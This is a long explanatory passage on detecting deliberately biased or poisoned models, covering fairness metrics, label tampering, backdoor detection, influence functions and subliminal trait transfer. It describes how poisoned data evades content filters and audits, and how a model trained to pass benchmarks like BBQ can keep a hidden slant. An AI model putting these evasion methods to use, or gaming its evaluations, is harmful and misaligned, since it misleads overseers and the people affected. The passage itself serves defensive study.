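*Measuring political bias in Claude* (Anthropic, November 2025) tested models with 1,350 pairs of prompts. Each pair asked for the same task from opposing sides, such as an essay in favour of each party's health policy. A grading model then judged whether the model being tested answered both prompts equally thoroughly and willingly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was even-handed in 94% of pairs, compared with 89% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 97% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Small differences between companies may depend on settings and on the grader, which in the main test was Claude Sonnet 4.5 itself. Anthropic published the test for others to repeat,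 and its greatest value here is probably that outsiders can run the same pairs on each new version of a model.

Both tests focus on American politics, so they probably would not detect a slant on a territorial dispute or towards one brand of printer unless someone wrote new prompts to test for it.

### Legal duties in the European Union

Article 10 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to examine their training, validation and test data for biases that could endanger health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. They must also take appropriate steps to detect, prevent and reduce those biases. High-risk systems include those that assess people's creditworthiness or screen job applicants.

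Article 15(5) covers security and requires high-risk systems to have measures, where appropriate, against attacks such as data poisoning. It concerns attacks by unauthorised third parties, so it doesn't obviously apply to a developer that skews its own model. Article 10, however, covers bias in the data whatever the cause.

Neither duty applies yet. A 2026 amendment, the Omnibus, moved the start date to December 2027 for high-risk uses such as lending and hiring, and to August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates.

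Privacy law complicates the checks, because nearly all of them require the developer to know which group each person belongs to. EU law tightly restricts the use of data on ethnicity, religion, health and some other characteristics. As adopted in 2024, Article 10(5) of the AI Act let providers of high-risk systems use such data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They had to show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be sufficient, and delete the sensitive data afterwards.

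The European Commission's proposal for the Omnibus would have moved this permission to a new Article 4a and extended it to other AI systems and to the organisations that use them. It would also have replaced "strictly necessary" with a looser test, which data-protection authorities opposed. A developer therefore has to go by the enacted wording, not the proposal. Sex and age are not among the specially restricted categories, so a lender can check for gaps between men and women without this permission.

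## What do these tools reveal about a deliberately skewed model, and what do they miss?

A standard bias check can detect the skew in the earlier loan example, but only if the lender chooses the right measure and has labels it can trust. An intruder had relabeled 240 repayments as defaults among group B borrowers in one district, and a flexible model learned to reproduce the altered labels exactly. The table shows what the lender would find by testing the model on all 10,000 records, first against the altered labels and then against the true ones.

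| Measure | Altered labels | True labels |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 100% | 97.6% |
| Share labelled "repaid" | A 60%, B 48% | A 60%, B 60% |
| Selection rate | A 60%, B 48% | A 60%, B 48% |
| Disparate impact ratio | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| True positive rate | A 100%, B 100% | A 100%, B 80% |
| Share of approved people who repaid | A 100%, B 100% | A 100%, B 100% |
| True positive rate, group B in the affected district | No result | 0% |

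With the altered labels, the model looks perfect to the lender and just passes the four-fifths rule. One more altered record would have lowered the ratio to 0.799. With the true labels, the lender sees that the model refuses a fifth of group B's good borrowers, including all those in the affected district.

Group B's true positive rate in that district is undefined because the altered labels list no group B borrower there as having repaid, which makes the denominator zero. A careful checker might find this missing rate more suspicious than any of the reported numbers.

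Even with true labels, the share of approved people who repaid doesn't reveal the skew. The model approves nobody who will default, so the share is 100% for both groups, and it leaves out the good borrowers the model refused. Northpointe defended COMPAS with a measure of this kind.

### When the test labels are false too

Error-based measures count a decision as correct if it matches the label, even if the label is false. *Fairness On The Ground* (2021) points out that many popular fairness measures assume the labels are true. It adds that papers often acknowledge that labels might be biased but rarely measure whether they are.

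These tools can give misleading results, as an experiment with images shows. In *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation*, Parikh, Frank and colleagues (2026) trained models to outline regions in photographs of faces, after shrinking the outlines in some of the women's training labels. They scored how well the models' outlines overlapped with the labels and compared the scores for men and women.

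| Share of women's labels altered | Gap measured on altered labels | Gap measured on true labels |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 11.4 points | 5.5 points |
| 75% | 10.0 points | 17.0 points |

The measured gap narrowed slightly while the true gap tripled, probably because a model can't match both the true and the false labels when half are altered, but can learn to match the false ones once they are the majority. Parikh and colleagues warn that a developer who tried to close the measured gap could widen the true gap. They simulated biased annotation rather than an attack, but a poisoner's labels could distort the scores in the same way.

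Unreliable labels can also produce a false alarm. In *False Confidence* (2026), Juni, Feragen and Parikh scored one model's outlines of neck bones in 76 medical images against experts' labels and against another model's output. With the other model's output as the labels, the disparate impact ratio was 1.0, indicating no disparity, yet the effect of age was statistically significant. The two models agreed closely, so the scores varied little from image to image, and a difference too small to matter clinically became statistically detectable. An experiment in *Investigating Label Bias and Representational Sources of Age-Related Disparities in Medical Segmentation* (2025) had also found that flawed benchmark labels misrepresent a model's disparities.

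An intruder can change a model's fairness score without changing the model. *Quantifying and mitigating the impact of label errors on model disparity metrics* (2023) found that altering the test labels alone was enough. Suppose the lender's model were unskewed and made no errors, and the 240 false defaults existed only in the lender's test file. The model would approve those 240 people, and the lender would count them as defaulters approved by mistake. Group B's false positive rate would appear to be 23% and group A's zero. The model would look too generous to group B, and a lender that adjusted it to compensate would skew it against them.

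A fairness test can miss a model's bias if it uses the same poisoned data the model was trained on. *On Adversarial Bias and the Robustness of Fair Machine Learning* (2020) tested models whose training guaranteed a small gap in error rates between groups. When the training data was poisoned, the guarantee still held on that data, but the models were much less fair on clean test data. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute summarises a proof that, after a certain attack, a model can look almost fair on the corrupted data.

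#### What a reference set adds

A reference set lets the lender calculate the right-hand column of the first table. Chan and Tong measured their poisoned models on held-out records. After very heavy poisoning, the equalised odds difference reached 1, the worst possible value, in four of twelve combinations of model and dataset. Anyone who calculated that measure for the targeted groups would have noticed. Chan and Tong say the attack may go undetected if nobody monitors the targeted group.

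Nobody appears to have published a direct test of how often AI Fairness 360, Fairlearn or Clarify detects a poisoned model. But researchers who study attacks on fairness mostly report the same measures these tools calculate, so their results are a reasonable guide to what the tools would show on the same data.

A lender will struggle to keep its reference set up to date. Once the skewed model is in use, it approves nobody from group B in the affected district, so the lender gets no new repayment data from them that could show the model is wrong. To get that data, the lender would have to approve some of these applicants despite the model and accept that some will default. Otherwise, it would have to rely on outcomes from before the model's launch.

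### A gap in selection rates doesn't reveal its cause

Selection rates depend only on the model's decisions, so false test labels can't distort them. In the loan example, the gap in selection rates is 12 points whichever labels the lender uses. *Social Bias Meets Data Bias* (2022) proves a related result for models trained on biased labels. If such a model has equal selection rates on the biased data, it also has equal selection rates on correctly labelled data. But if it has equal true positive rates on the biased data, those rates may not be equal on correctly labelled data.

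However, the gap might exist because Group B really repays less often, because loan officers recorded its payments unfairly, or because the lender sampled its records badly. The labels show the same 12-point gap, which suggests that it was in the data before training. But the labels can't be used to check whether the gap is genuine, because the intruder changed them.

*Evaluating Fairness Metrics in the Presence of Dataset Bias* (2018) comes close to testing this problem directly. The researchers added known biases to some datasets, left one unaltered, and compared several metrics. In their first experiment, every metric showed the least bias in the unaltered dataset. In a second, where the groups differed in their true outcomes, every metric showed significant bias even in the unaltered dataset, and most barely changed when the labels were biased. The researchers could compare each dataset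 with an unaltered one, but they point out that someone using these metrics in practice normally has a single dataset and has to interpret its score without a comparison.

If earlier copies of the lender's file showed a gap close to zero for years and then a jump to 12 points in one batch, tampering would be a more plausible explanation than a long-standing difference in repayment. A new branch or a change in lending policy could also cause such a jump, so the lender would still have to investigate.

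Equal selection rates can also hide a skew. If 72% of group B would repay a loan, against 60% of group A, a skewed model could refuse one in six of group B's good borrowers and make no other mistakes. It would then approve 60% of each group, and its disparate impact ratio would be 1.0.

### What it costs to look at smaller groups

The harm in the loan example falls entirely in one district. The model approves no one from group B there, but elsewhere it approves 60% of them, the same rate as for group A. Group B's overall approval rate of 48% is an average across all districts. A lender that measured each district separately would find the problem at once, even with the altered labels, because selection rates don't depend on the labels.

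Milder skews are much harder to find, because measurements of small groups are imprecise. Suppose the lender tests a model on 800 people from group A and 200 from group B, and finds a 5-point gap in selection rates. If the true rate is about 60% in both groups, the standard error of the gap, which is the typical size of a difference due to chance, is

√(0.6 × 0.4/800 + 0.6 × 0.4/200) ≈ 0.039

or 3.9 points. The observed gap is only about 1.3 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large, in one direction or the other, in about one test in five.

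Most of the uncertainty comes from the smaller group. If the lender tested a million people from group A and still only 200 from group B, the gap would be about 1.4 standard errors. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real 5-point gap at the usual 5% significance level, the lender would need about 4,700 applicants with the groups in the same proportions, including 940 from group B.

Slicing makes the groups even smaller. In a slice with 80 people from group A and 20 from group B, a gap must exceed about 24 percentage points to be statistically significant at the 5% level. The gap in the affected district would be well above that if the model approved about 60% of group A there, as it does elsewhere. If the skew had lowered group B's selection rate in the district by 20 points instead of 60, the lender would miss it more often than not.

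#### Many slices, many false alarms

A lender that doesn't know where a model might be skewed has to check many subgroups. Twenty districts, two sexes and five age bands make 200 combinations. If the lender compares groups A and B in each at the 5% level, it should expect about 10 significant gaps even if the model treats everyone alike. It could easily mistake a real skew in one district for another of these chance results.

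The lender could require stronger evidence for a gap in each slice. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, which keeps the chance of even one false alarm to 5% or less. But the gap in the slice of 100 people would then have to exceed roughly 45 points. Filling 200 slices of that size would also take 20,000 applicants.

It is usually better to use the first round of tests to find possible skews, then retest the flagged slices on new records. Only about one in twenty false alarms should recur, so ten false alarms would fall to an average of 0.5, while a large, real skew should appear again. The second round needs new applicants from each flagged slice, which could take months in a small district.

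A single summary figure doesn't avoid the problem. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (2022) points out that measures summarising disparities across many groups, such as the gap between the best-treated and worst-treated groups, can themselves be biased in the statistical sense. Suppose a model has a true selection rate of 60% in each of 20 groups, and a tester samples 100 people from each. Chance alone will produce a gap between the highest and lowest sampled rates of about 18 percentage points on average. A developer who compared that gap with zero would conclude that a fair model was badly biased.

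### When nobody recorded the groups

A lender that has no usable data on ethnicity can estimate group membership from information such as surnames and addresses, but wrong guesses make the gap in selection rates look smaller. Suppose the lender's method recognises 70% of group B and wrongly places 600 members of group A in group B. If the mistakes are unrelated to the model's decisions, the selection rates will appear to be 59.1% for group A and 51.6% for group B. The ratio of the two rates rises from 0.80 to 0.87, so a model that barely passes the four-fifths rule seems to pass comfortably.

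The lender can still compare approvals by district without any data on ethnicity. A sudden fall in one district's approvals would be a reason to investigate. This works only if the skew matches a grouping already in the lender's records, such as district.

### A planted stereotype that content filters missed

Screening training text for offensive content can miss a slant planted in a language model. In *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data* (August 2026), Cho, Kim and colleagues trained three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on synthetic data, which is text written by another model. The data consisted of stories and computer code that never mentioned the targeted group. Two safety models screened about 30,000 of the training examples. One flagged 85 as unsafe and the other 425, for reasons such as violence in horror stories, but neither flagged any for the planted stereotype.

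The trained models nevertheless became more biased. Their BBQ bias scores, which have a maximum of 100, rose by an average of 14.2 points across four stereotypes. The average rise was about 20 points for models trained on stories and 8 for those trained on code.

These figures average the highest score each model reached during training, so they overstate what a tester would find at a fixed stopping point. One Llama model's bias against Muslims had risen by 31.7 points after three passes over the data and by 46.3 after six, and only the second figure counts towards the average. Training on stories in general doesn't seem to cause the effect, because neutral stories left that model's score close to where it began. The bias also appeared in free-form answers. For three of the stereotypes, the share of answers that a grading model judged biased rose from about 20% to between 47% and 80%.

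Ordinary performance tests might reveal the problem, although Cho and colleagues report that general capability scores barely moved. Their table gives changes such as −0.12 and calls them percentage points, but they are more likely to be fractions. One listed change is −0.04 on a programming test with fewer than 1,000 problems, and 0.04 percentage points would be less than half of one problem. If the figures are fractions, the Llama model's score on a science test fell by 12 points. A developer could hardly overlook that, although fine-tuning on ordinary stories might cause a similar fall.

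The results for rich and poor people are another example of how an average can hide a rise in bias against one group. In the Llama model trained on stories, bias against poor people rose by 21.9 points while the score for rich people fell by 15.8, so the equally weighted average rose by only 3 points. In the Mistral model, bias against poor people rose by 7.6 points and the score for rich people fell by 14.9. The average therefore fell by nearly 4 points, and the model would have looked less biased than before.

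Cho and colleagues' own data screen flagged 15 of 24 biased datasets and none of 12 neutral ones, but users must first name the slant they suspect.

### Slants nobody thought to test

BBQ detected the planted stereotypes partly because Cho and colleagues had taken them from BBQ. A real attacker has no reason to choose a slant that a public benchmark covers. For example, a model could favour one airline in every answer without changing its BBQ score.

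General-purpose detectors don't reliably catch deliberate skewing either. Standard ones missed the slant in the distillation study by Chaudhari and colleagues, who point out that a defender doesn't know which slant an attacker has chosen. Most such tools look for abuse or hostility towards groups, so they can miss a polite recommendation of one shop over another.

Statistical tests of the training data have a similar limit. *Statistically Testing Training Data for Unwanted Error Patterns using Rule-Oriented Regression* (2025) presents a method for testing whether someone has manipulated a dataset. Its users describe the suspicious pattern as a rule before they see the data. This helps them avoid mistaking one of many chance patterns for tampering, but they can test only for patterns they already suspect.

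Testers can improve their odds of finding a slant by asking who would gain from it. A company that runs a shopping assistant could test every brand in its largest product categories, and a news service could test each party and disputed territory it covers. However, each added test makes false alarms more likely. If a company tests 300 brands at the 5% level, it should expect about 15 to look favoured or disfavoured by chance.

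#### Behaviour that needs a trigger

A bias check measures how a model responds to the inputs in the test, so it can't detect a slant that only other inputs trigger. If the trigger is an invented phrase, an ordinary test set is unlikely to contain it. If the trigger occurs in one request in 10,000, a random sample of 1,000 requests has about a 10% chance of including it. Even if the sample does include it, a single strange answer might look like an ordinary mistake.

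Ordinary triggers are easier to test for, provided testers think of them. Writing the same questions in several dialects and languages would have exposed the hostility to African American Vernacular English that Abbas and colleagues planted, though it would have made the test longer.

### When the developer wants the skew

A developer usually chooses its own tests, so it can make a model it has skewed look fair without publishing a false number. In the loan example, a dishonest lender could truthfully report perfect accuracy against its own records, equal true positive rates and a disparate impact ratio of 0.80. It could leave out the district figures, or say it had too few applicants there to draw conclusions.

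Small samples also help such a developer. With 800 people from group A and 200 from group B, a real 5-point gap would fail to reach statistical significance about three times in four, and the developer could then report no significant difference. An outside reader should check the sample size and the range of gaps consistent with the result. In this test, an observed gap of 5 points would be consistent with a true gap of anywhere from about 13 points against group B to 3 points in its favour.

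An outside auditor can still be deceived if the company supplies the data. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (2025) argues that fairness audits depend on the audited company's good faith, and shows mathematically that a company could supply a manipulated sample that meets a fairness condition but is hard to distinguish from the original data. It compares this with the Volkswagen scandal, in which the company built cars to recognise an emissions test and temporarily comply with the limits. A chatbot's developer could similarly train the model on a published benchmark such as BBQ, so that it gives good answers there but keeps its slant elsewhere.

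An auditor would be in a stronger position if it drew its own sample from the company's live decisions, without notice, and kept its reference set private. It would also need the power to demand those decisions and a way to check that the company's log of them was complete. Outsiders can test a public chatbot by sending it their own questions, which the company can't easily tell apart from ordinary use. They can rarely test a lender's model this way, because each test would require a loan application from a person with a credit history.

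## Can the altered records be found in the data?

Once a bias check has found a gap, an investigator can look for the records that caused it. The main methods are to look for labels that differ from those of similar records, unusual patterns in how a model represents the records, records with a large effect on the gap, and sources that supply too many odd records. These methods cover only the records still in the file. If an intruder had deleted the records of a district's successful borrowers, there would be nothing to flag, and the lender would need an earlier copy of the file to see what was missing.

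### Labels that disagree with similar records

The simplest check assumes that similar people usually have similar outcomes. The investigator describes each applicant by a few numbers, such as income, debt and years in work, and finds the ten or so closest records. If most of them have the opposite label, the check flags the applicant's record. A single false record among true ones, like those in Alparslan's experiments, should often stand out.

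The result depends on how the check defines similarity. In the loan example, an intruder relabelled all 240 group B borrowers in one district who had repaid. If the comparison includes group and district, an altered record's neighbours are mostly other group B borrowers from the same district, and the file now lists all of them as defaulters. Their labels match the altered record's, so the check finds nothing. If the lender leaves out group and district, the neighbours come from the whole file, where most people with similar finances repaid, and many of the altered records should stand out. The check is therefore worth running with several definitions of similarity.

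The 4,000 genuine defaults in the lender's file also cause false alarms. If one in ten of those borrowers had finances typical of people who repay, the check would flag 400 accurate records, more than the intruder altered. This is a bigger problem in lending than in image recognition, because people with good incomes sometimes lose their jobs and default, whereas a photograph of a cat labelled "dog" is almost certainly a mistake.

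### Unusual directions inside a model

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, look for altered records in a trained model's internal representations, the lists of numbers that its layers compute for each input. Their method has five steps:

1. Train a model on the suspect data.
2. Take all the records with one label and collect each one's representation, *R*(*x*), from one of the model's later layers.
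3. Subtract the average representation, *R̄*, and find the direction *v* along which the records vary most.
4. Give each record the score ((*R*(*x*) − *R̄*) · *v*)², which is high if the record lies far out along that direction.
5. Remove the highest-scoring records, repeat for the other labels, and train again.

If the planted records share a feature that the model relies on, they cluster away from the rest, which shifts the direction of greatest variation towards them.

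Tran and colleagues tested this on backdoors by adding 250 or 500 planted images to a standard image dataset with 5,000 images per label. In nine of the 16 tests in their main results, the method removed every planted image. In the worst test, 57 of 250 remained, but after retraining the trigger worked only 2.0% of the time, down from 74.2%. The method removes 1.5 times as many records as the investigator believes are altered. With 250 planted images, it removed 375, so at least 125 genuine images were removed too.

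The investigator has to guess the number of altered records in advance, and small numbers are harder to separate. Tran and colleagues prove that the method can work if

‖*μ*ₕ − *μ*ₐ‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε

Here *μ*ₕ and *μ*ₐ are the average representations of the honest and altered records, σ² is an upper limit on the variance of either set in any direction, and ε is the altered share. The condition requires the two averages to be about 11σ apart if 5% of the records are altered, and about 35σ apart if 0.5% are. The method can succeed with less separation, and Tran and colleagues call the constant 6 somewhat arbitrary.

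Researchers have since applied the method to models of computer code, as in *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025). But the method doesn't catch every backdoor. In *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019), it found no planted images in most tests, even though the researchers had specified which category to search.

A skew with no trigger is probably harder to find this way. The 240 altered loan records make up 5.7% of all those labelled "defaulted", which is a promising share. But they have no artificial mark. They all come from one group and district, as do 160 genuine defaulters, so even if the method picked out that feature perfectly, it would flag all 400 people. The direction of greatest variation might just as easily reflect an ordinary difference, such as that between rich and poor defaulters.

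### Tracing a gap back to individual records

A more direct approach is to delete one record, retrain the model and see whether the gap shrinks. For the lender's file, that would take 10,000 training runs. Influence functions estimate the result from a single trained model. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted them from statistics to modern machine learning. The influence of a training record *z* on a test case *t* is

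*I*(*z*, *t*) = −∇*L*(*t*, θ̂)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*, θ̂)

- *L* is the penalty for a wrong prediction, and θ̂ is the set of trained parameters.
- ∇*L* is the gradient, a list with one number per parameter that gives how fast the penalty rises as that parameter increases.
- *H* is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives of the average training penalty. It measures how strongly the training data as a whole resist a change in the parameters, and *H*⁻¹ is its inverse.
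- ᵀ means that one multiplies the two lists together, number by number, and adds up the results.

The formula follows because training stops where the average penalty is lowest, and the gradient of that average is zero there. A little extra weight *w* on record *z* adds *w*∇*L*(*z*, θ̂) to the gradient. To bring the gradient back to zero, the parameters have to move by about −*wH*⁻¹∇*L*(*z*, θ̂). The first term in the formula converts this movement into a change in the penalty on the test case. Each of the *n* training records has a weight of 1/*n*, so removing *z* changes the test penalty by about −*I*(*z*, *t*)/*n*.

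To start from a gap that a bias tool has found, the investigator replaces the test penalty with the gap, *G*:

*I*(*z*, *G*) = −∇*G*(θ̂)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*, θ̂)

*G* has to change smoothly with the parameters, so it can't be a count of approvals. The lender could use the model's average predicted chance of repayment for group A's good borrowers minus the average for group B's, calculated on a reference set. It would then sort the training records by *I*(*z*, *G*). The records at the top do the most to widen the gap.

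In *Understanding Instance-Level Impact of Fairness Constraints*, Wang, Wang and Liu (2022) propose a ranking of this kind to identify suspicious training examples. They report that training on a subset chosen by influence reduced unfairness but also lowered accuracy. *On the Cause of Unfairness* (2023) describes other studies that estimate how removing or reweighting records would affect fairness.

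#### What the ranking measures

The simple lending model from earlier gives everyone from group B in the district the same predicted chance of repayment, which is the share of them labelled "repaid". After an intruder relabels 41 records, 199 of the 400 carry that label. The predicted chance is then 49.75%, so the model refuses them all.

According to the formula, removing any one record labelled "defaulted" would raise the predicted chance by 0.124 percentage points, which is very close to the true figure of 0.125. But all 201 records with that label get the same score, and only 41 of them are false. Influence measures how much a record contributes to the refusals, and a true default contributes as much as a false one. The ranking is still useful because about 20% of those 201 records are altered, compared with 0.41% of the whole file. A clerk who checked them against bank statements would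 find false ones about 50 times as often as by checking records at random.

The estimates for single records don't add up to the effect of removing those records together. Removing all 41 altered records would raise the predicted chance by 5.7 points, while the individual estimates sum to 5.1. For all 201 records labelled "defaulted", the estimates sum to 25 points, but the true change is 50. *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* (Basu, You and Feizi, 2019) explains that the usual approximation can be inaccurate for a whole group because removing it changes the model's parameters a lot. The paper adds a correction that brought the estimates closer to the true values in linear models.

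Koh and Liang found that estimated and actual changes matched closely for a logistic regression model that recognised handwritten digits. The derivation assumes that training reached the lowest possible penalty and that the penalty follows a bowl-shaped curve with a single minimum. Both assumptions are usually false for neural networks.

### How well attribution works on language models

Data attribution, or tracing a model's behaviour back to its training examples, is much harder in large language models. *Toward Efficient Influence Function* (2025) points out that each gradient is as large as the model itself. For a model with 7 billion parameters, storing the gradient at two bytes per parameter would take 14 gigabytes for every training record. Researchers therefore compress the gradients and approximate the Hessian. The effect of any one record also shrinks as the dataset grows, which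 makes it harder to measure.

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested whether the top-ranked examples are the relevant ones. They trained small models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, with and without the sentences that contained a particular grammatical pattern or fact. They then took the cases that only the model trained on the full data got right and counted how many of the ten highest-ranked sentences contained the pattern or fact.

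The best results ranged from 86% for phrases such as "there are few" to 30% for words such as "himself". For facts, the figure was at most 35%. In the model trained on Wikipedia, about two-thirds of the top-ranked sentences for a fact mentioned only one of the two things it connected, such as Paris but not France. These sentences may well have helped the model, but they don't state the fact. Sindlinger and colleagues warn that influence estimates could lead to "unwarranted blame". They also cite a study of models with 7 and 35 billion parameters, in which documents that supported a fact appeared among the top 500 in only 30–55% of cases.

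Tracing what a model learned back to its training documents is harder when many documents repeat the same claim, as someone trying to skew a model is likely to make them do. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on invented facts, so they knew which documents had taught it each fact. When one document stated each fact, a method called TRAK found the right document about 90% of the time. When 50 differently worded documents stated each fact, TRAK found less than 10% of those documents. A second method, EK-FAC, fell from 70% to 45%.

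Yu and colleagues traced much of the problem to how these methods score a document. The few words that state the fact have a strong effect, but averaging over the whole document dilutes it. The usual penalty also has almost no gradient for a word the model already predicts confidently. If the model gives the right word a probability of 99%, the gradient is only 1% as large as under the alternative they recommend. Using that alternative and counting only the highest-scoring words raised the share of correct documents found by 35 to 72 percentage points, depending on the method.

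The improvement partly carried over to an existing test with real facts. Removing the documents that EK-FAC ranked highest and retraining the model lowered its accuracy on those facts by 30% before the two changes and by 46% with both. This is encouraging, but Yu and colleagues tested only one-token answers, and a general lean towards a country or a brand has no single right word to trace. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) also notes several studies in which influence estimates corresponded only weakly to the actual effects of removing or reweighting the examples.

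Word search is a strong alternative to attribution methods. A standard formula that ranks documents by the words they share with the question did well throughout the tests by Yu and colleagues, although Sindlinger and colleagues found it worse than the best attribution method on most properties. An investigator who suspects a slant towards one company should probably start by searching for the company's name.

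### Why most flagged records may be genuine

A detector can be accurate and still flag mostly honest records, because honest records are far more common. Suppose one catches 90% of altered records and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones. In the lender's file of 10,000 records, it would produce these results:

| | Records | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered | 240 | 216 | 24 |
| Clean | 9,760 | 488 | 9,272 |
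| Total | 10,000 | 704 | 9,296 |

Only 216 of the 704 flagged records, or 31%, are altered. In general, the share of flags that are correct is

π*s* / (π*s* + (1 − π)*f*)

where π is the altered share of the data, *s* is the share of altered records that the detector catches, and *f* is the share of clean records that it wrongly flags.

This is good enough for the lender, whose clerks could check 704 records against bank statements in a few weeks and would find most of the false labels.

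False flags are a much bigger problem at the scale of a web crawl. Suppose a billion documents include 250 planted ones, and a detector catches all of them while wrongly flagging only 0.01% of the rest. It would produce about 100,000 false flags, or 400 for every planted document. At the 5% false-alarm rate from the lender's example, it would produce about 50 million. For even half the flags to be correct, the detector could wrongly flag at most one in four million clean documents.

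A second check on the flagged records can help a lot if it makes different mistakes from the first. If the lender ran another equally accurate detector on its 704 flagged records, and the two detectors' errors were independent, about 194 altered and 24 clean records would still be flagged, so 89% of the remaining flags would be correct. But methods that use the same model or the same idea of similarity tend to make the same mistakes, so the second check should use different information, such as where each record came from.

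### Grouping records by source

Weak evidence about individual records can add up to strong evidence about whoever supplied them. The investigator identifies the source of each record, such as a user account, a labelling contractor or a website. The investigator then counts the flagged records from each source and compares the counts with what chance would produce.

Suppose the lender's 10,000 records arrived in 25 uploads of 400 each. A clean upload should have about 20 false flags, give or take four or five. If all 240 altered records came in one upload, that upload would have about 224 flags (216 correct and eight false). The lender would easily spot the upload, though it couldn't be sure which records in it were altered. It could also retrain the model 25 times, leaving out a different upload each time, to see which one caused the gap.

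An attacker can defeat this by spreading the altered records across uploads. If 240 altered records were divided evenly among the 25 uploads, each upload would have about 28 flags and none would stand out. The Pravda network's hundreds of sites would similarly defeat a count by website, so the investigator might need to group sites by owner or by shared text.

If the intruder edited the archive after the records were uploaded, grouping them by original uploader would point to the wrong person. The lender would have to group them by whoever last changed them, which it can do only if its system kept that information.

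### When no record mentions the trait

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning, in which a student model picks up a teacher model's trait from data that never mentions it. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, largely followed their design. They told a teacher model that it loved a certain animal and asked it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers. They discarded answers containing anything but numbers and separators, and kept 10,000 examples. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on these examples, without the instruction about the animal, and asked it 50 questions about its preferences, 100 times each.

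When the teacher's animal was the wolf, one student named it in 50.4% of answers, compared with 8.9% for the original model. However, the effect largely depended on a standard opening instruction, used in training, that identified the student as Qwen. Without that instruction, the student named the wolf in 12.9% of answers.

According to *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026), Cloud and colleagues found that a preference passed between models with the same base but not, for example, from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. They suggested that when two models start from the same parameters, a change that brings the student's numbers closer to the teacher's also brings its other behaviour closer.

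Later work suggests that a shared base makes the effect much stronger but isn't essential. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) compared many pairs of small models and counted the runs in which the student gave the teacher's animal a higher probability than any control student did.

| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median rise in those runs |
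|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting parameters, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting parameters, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting parameters and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architectures | 14% | 2.5 points |

The medians leave out runs with no clear effect, so the typical transfer between unlike models was even smaller. But in one run the rise was 61 points, even though the two models had different starting parameters and data order.

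The two teams also got different results when they retrained every parameter instead of only the ones LoRA adds. Nief and colleagues found that the effect disappeared, while Tang and colleagues still observed it, though in a much smaller model. The conflicting results are another reason not to rely on full retraining as a defence.

Students can also learn to treat people differently by sex. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher to answer in French when a request contained a woman's name. A student trained on the teacher's number sequences, which contained neither names nor French, answered in French for 23.5% of requests with women's names and none of those with men's. In several of their experiments, transfer was stronger when the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next token than when it learned only from the finished text. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal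 Learning* (2026) found that a student sometimes moves more towards a related trait, such as a similar colour, than towards the teacher's own, so a test for the exact trait could understate the effect.

Nobody could find these traits by reading the records, just as the safety models that Cho and colleagues used failed to flag a planted stereotype in stories and code. A statistical comparison might work better. Tang and colleagues created random sequences that copied only how often the teacher used each number, and these preserved 40–92% of the transfer in one family of models but only 5–36% in another. A developer might therefore notice that the teacher's numbers were distributed differently from those of an unaltered copy, but number frequencies don't account for all of the transfer.

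A record of where the data came from would be more useful. If developers know which model generated a dataset, and under what instructions, they can test that model for slants directly and leave out everything it wrote. Without that record, they would have little reason to suspect a file of number sequences.

### What a cluster of odd records proves

A cluster of false records from one source is evidence of tampering that no fairness measure can provide, but honest mistakes also cluster. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) notes that label errors are common where developers rely on rough automatic rules or non-expert workers and can't afford quality control. A faulty rule or a misunderstood instruction can lead one contractor to produce hundreds of identical errors.

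Suppose that one upload in 100 contains a cluster of honest errors and one in 1,000 contains tampering. Before looking at the details, an investigator who finds a cluster should think honest error ten times as likely as tampering. In the loan example, the details favor tampering. A fault that swapped the two labels would also have turned the district's 160 genuine defaults into repayments, and would probably have affected group A, but every change went against group B. If honest faults produced such a one-sided pattern only once in 100 times, and intruders nearly always did, tampering would become about ten times as likely as honest error.

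However, prejudiced staff could produce the same pattern, as at the first hypothetical lender described earlier, so the investigator would still need the edit log. If the log recorded one account changing 240 labels in a single session, months after the loans ended, few innocent explanations would remain.

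## Can the skew be seen inside the model as it trains?

The skew can sometimes be seen inside the model, at least during fine-tuning. Researchers can detect some changes in a language model's character from the numbers it computes internally, but they need either a named trait to look for or another model for comparison. These methods are meant for neural networks. A decision tree has no internal layers to examine, though a lender can read its rules directly.

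At each layer, a language model represents every token as a list of numbers called activations, like those Tran and colleagues searched for signs of backdoors. If we treat the list as a point in space, any change in the numbers has a direction. Some concepts correspond roughly to particular directions. In an early model of word meanings, for example, taking the numbers for "king", subtracting those for "man" and adding those for "woman" gave a result close to the numbers for "queen".

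### Finding the direction of a trait

In 2025, Chen and colleagues applied this idea to personality in Anthropic's work on persona vectors, which are directions for traits such as evil, sycophancy (excessive agreement and flattery) and hallucination. They developed the method on models already trained to follow instructions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes the procedure:

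1. Give a capable language model the trait's name and a short description. It writes pairs of instructions, one meant to bring out the trait and the other to suppress it.
2. Have the model under study answer questions under both sets of instructions.
3. Record its activations at one layer and average them over each answer.
4. Subtract the average for answers without the trait from the average for answers with it. The result is the persona vector, *v*.
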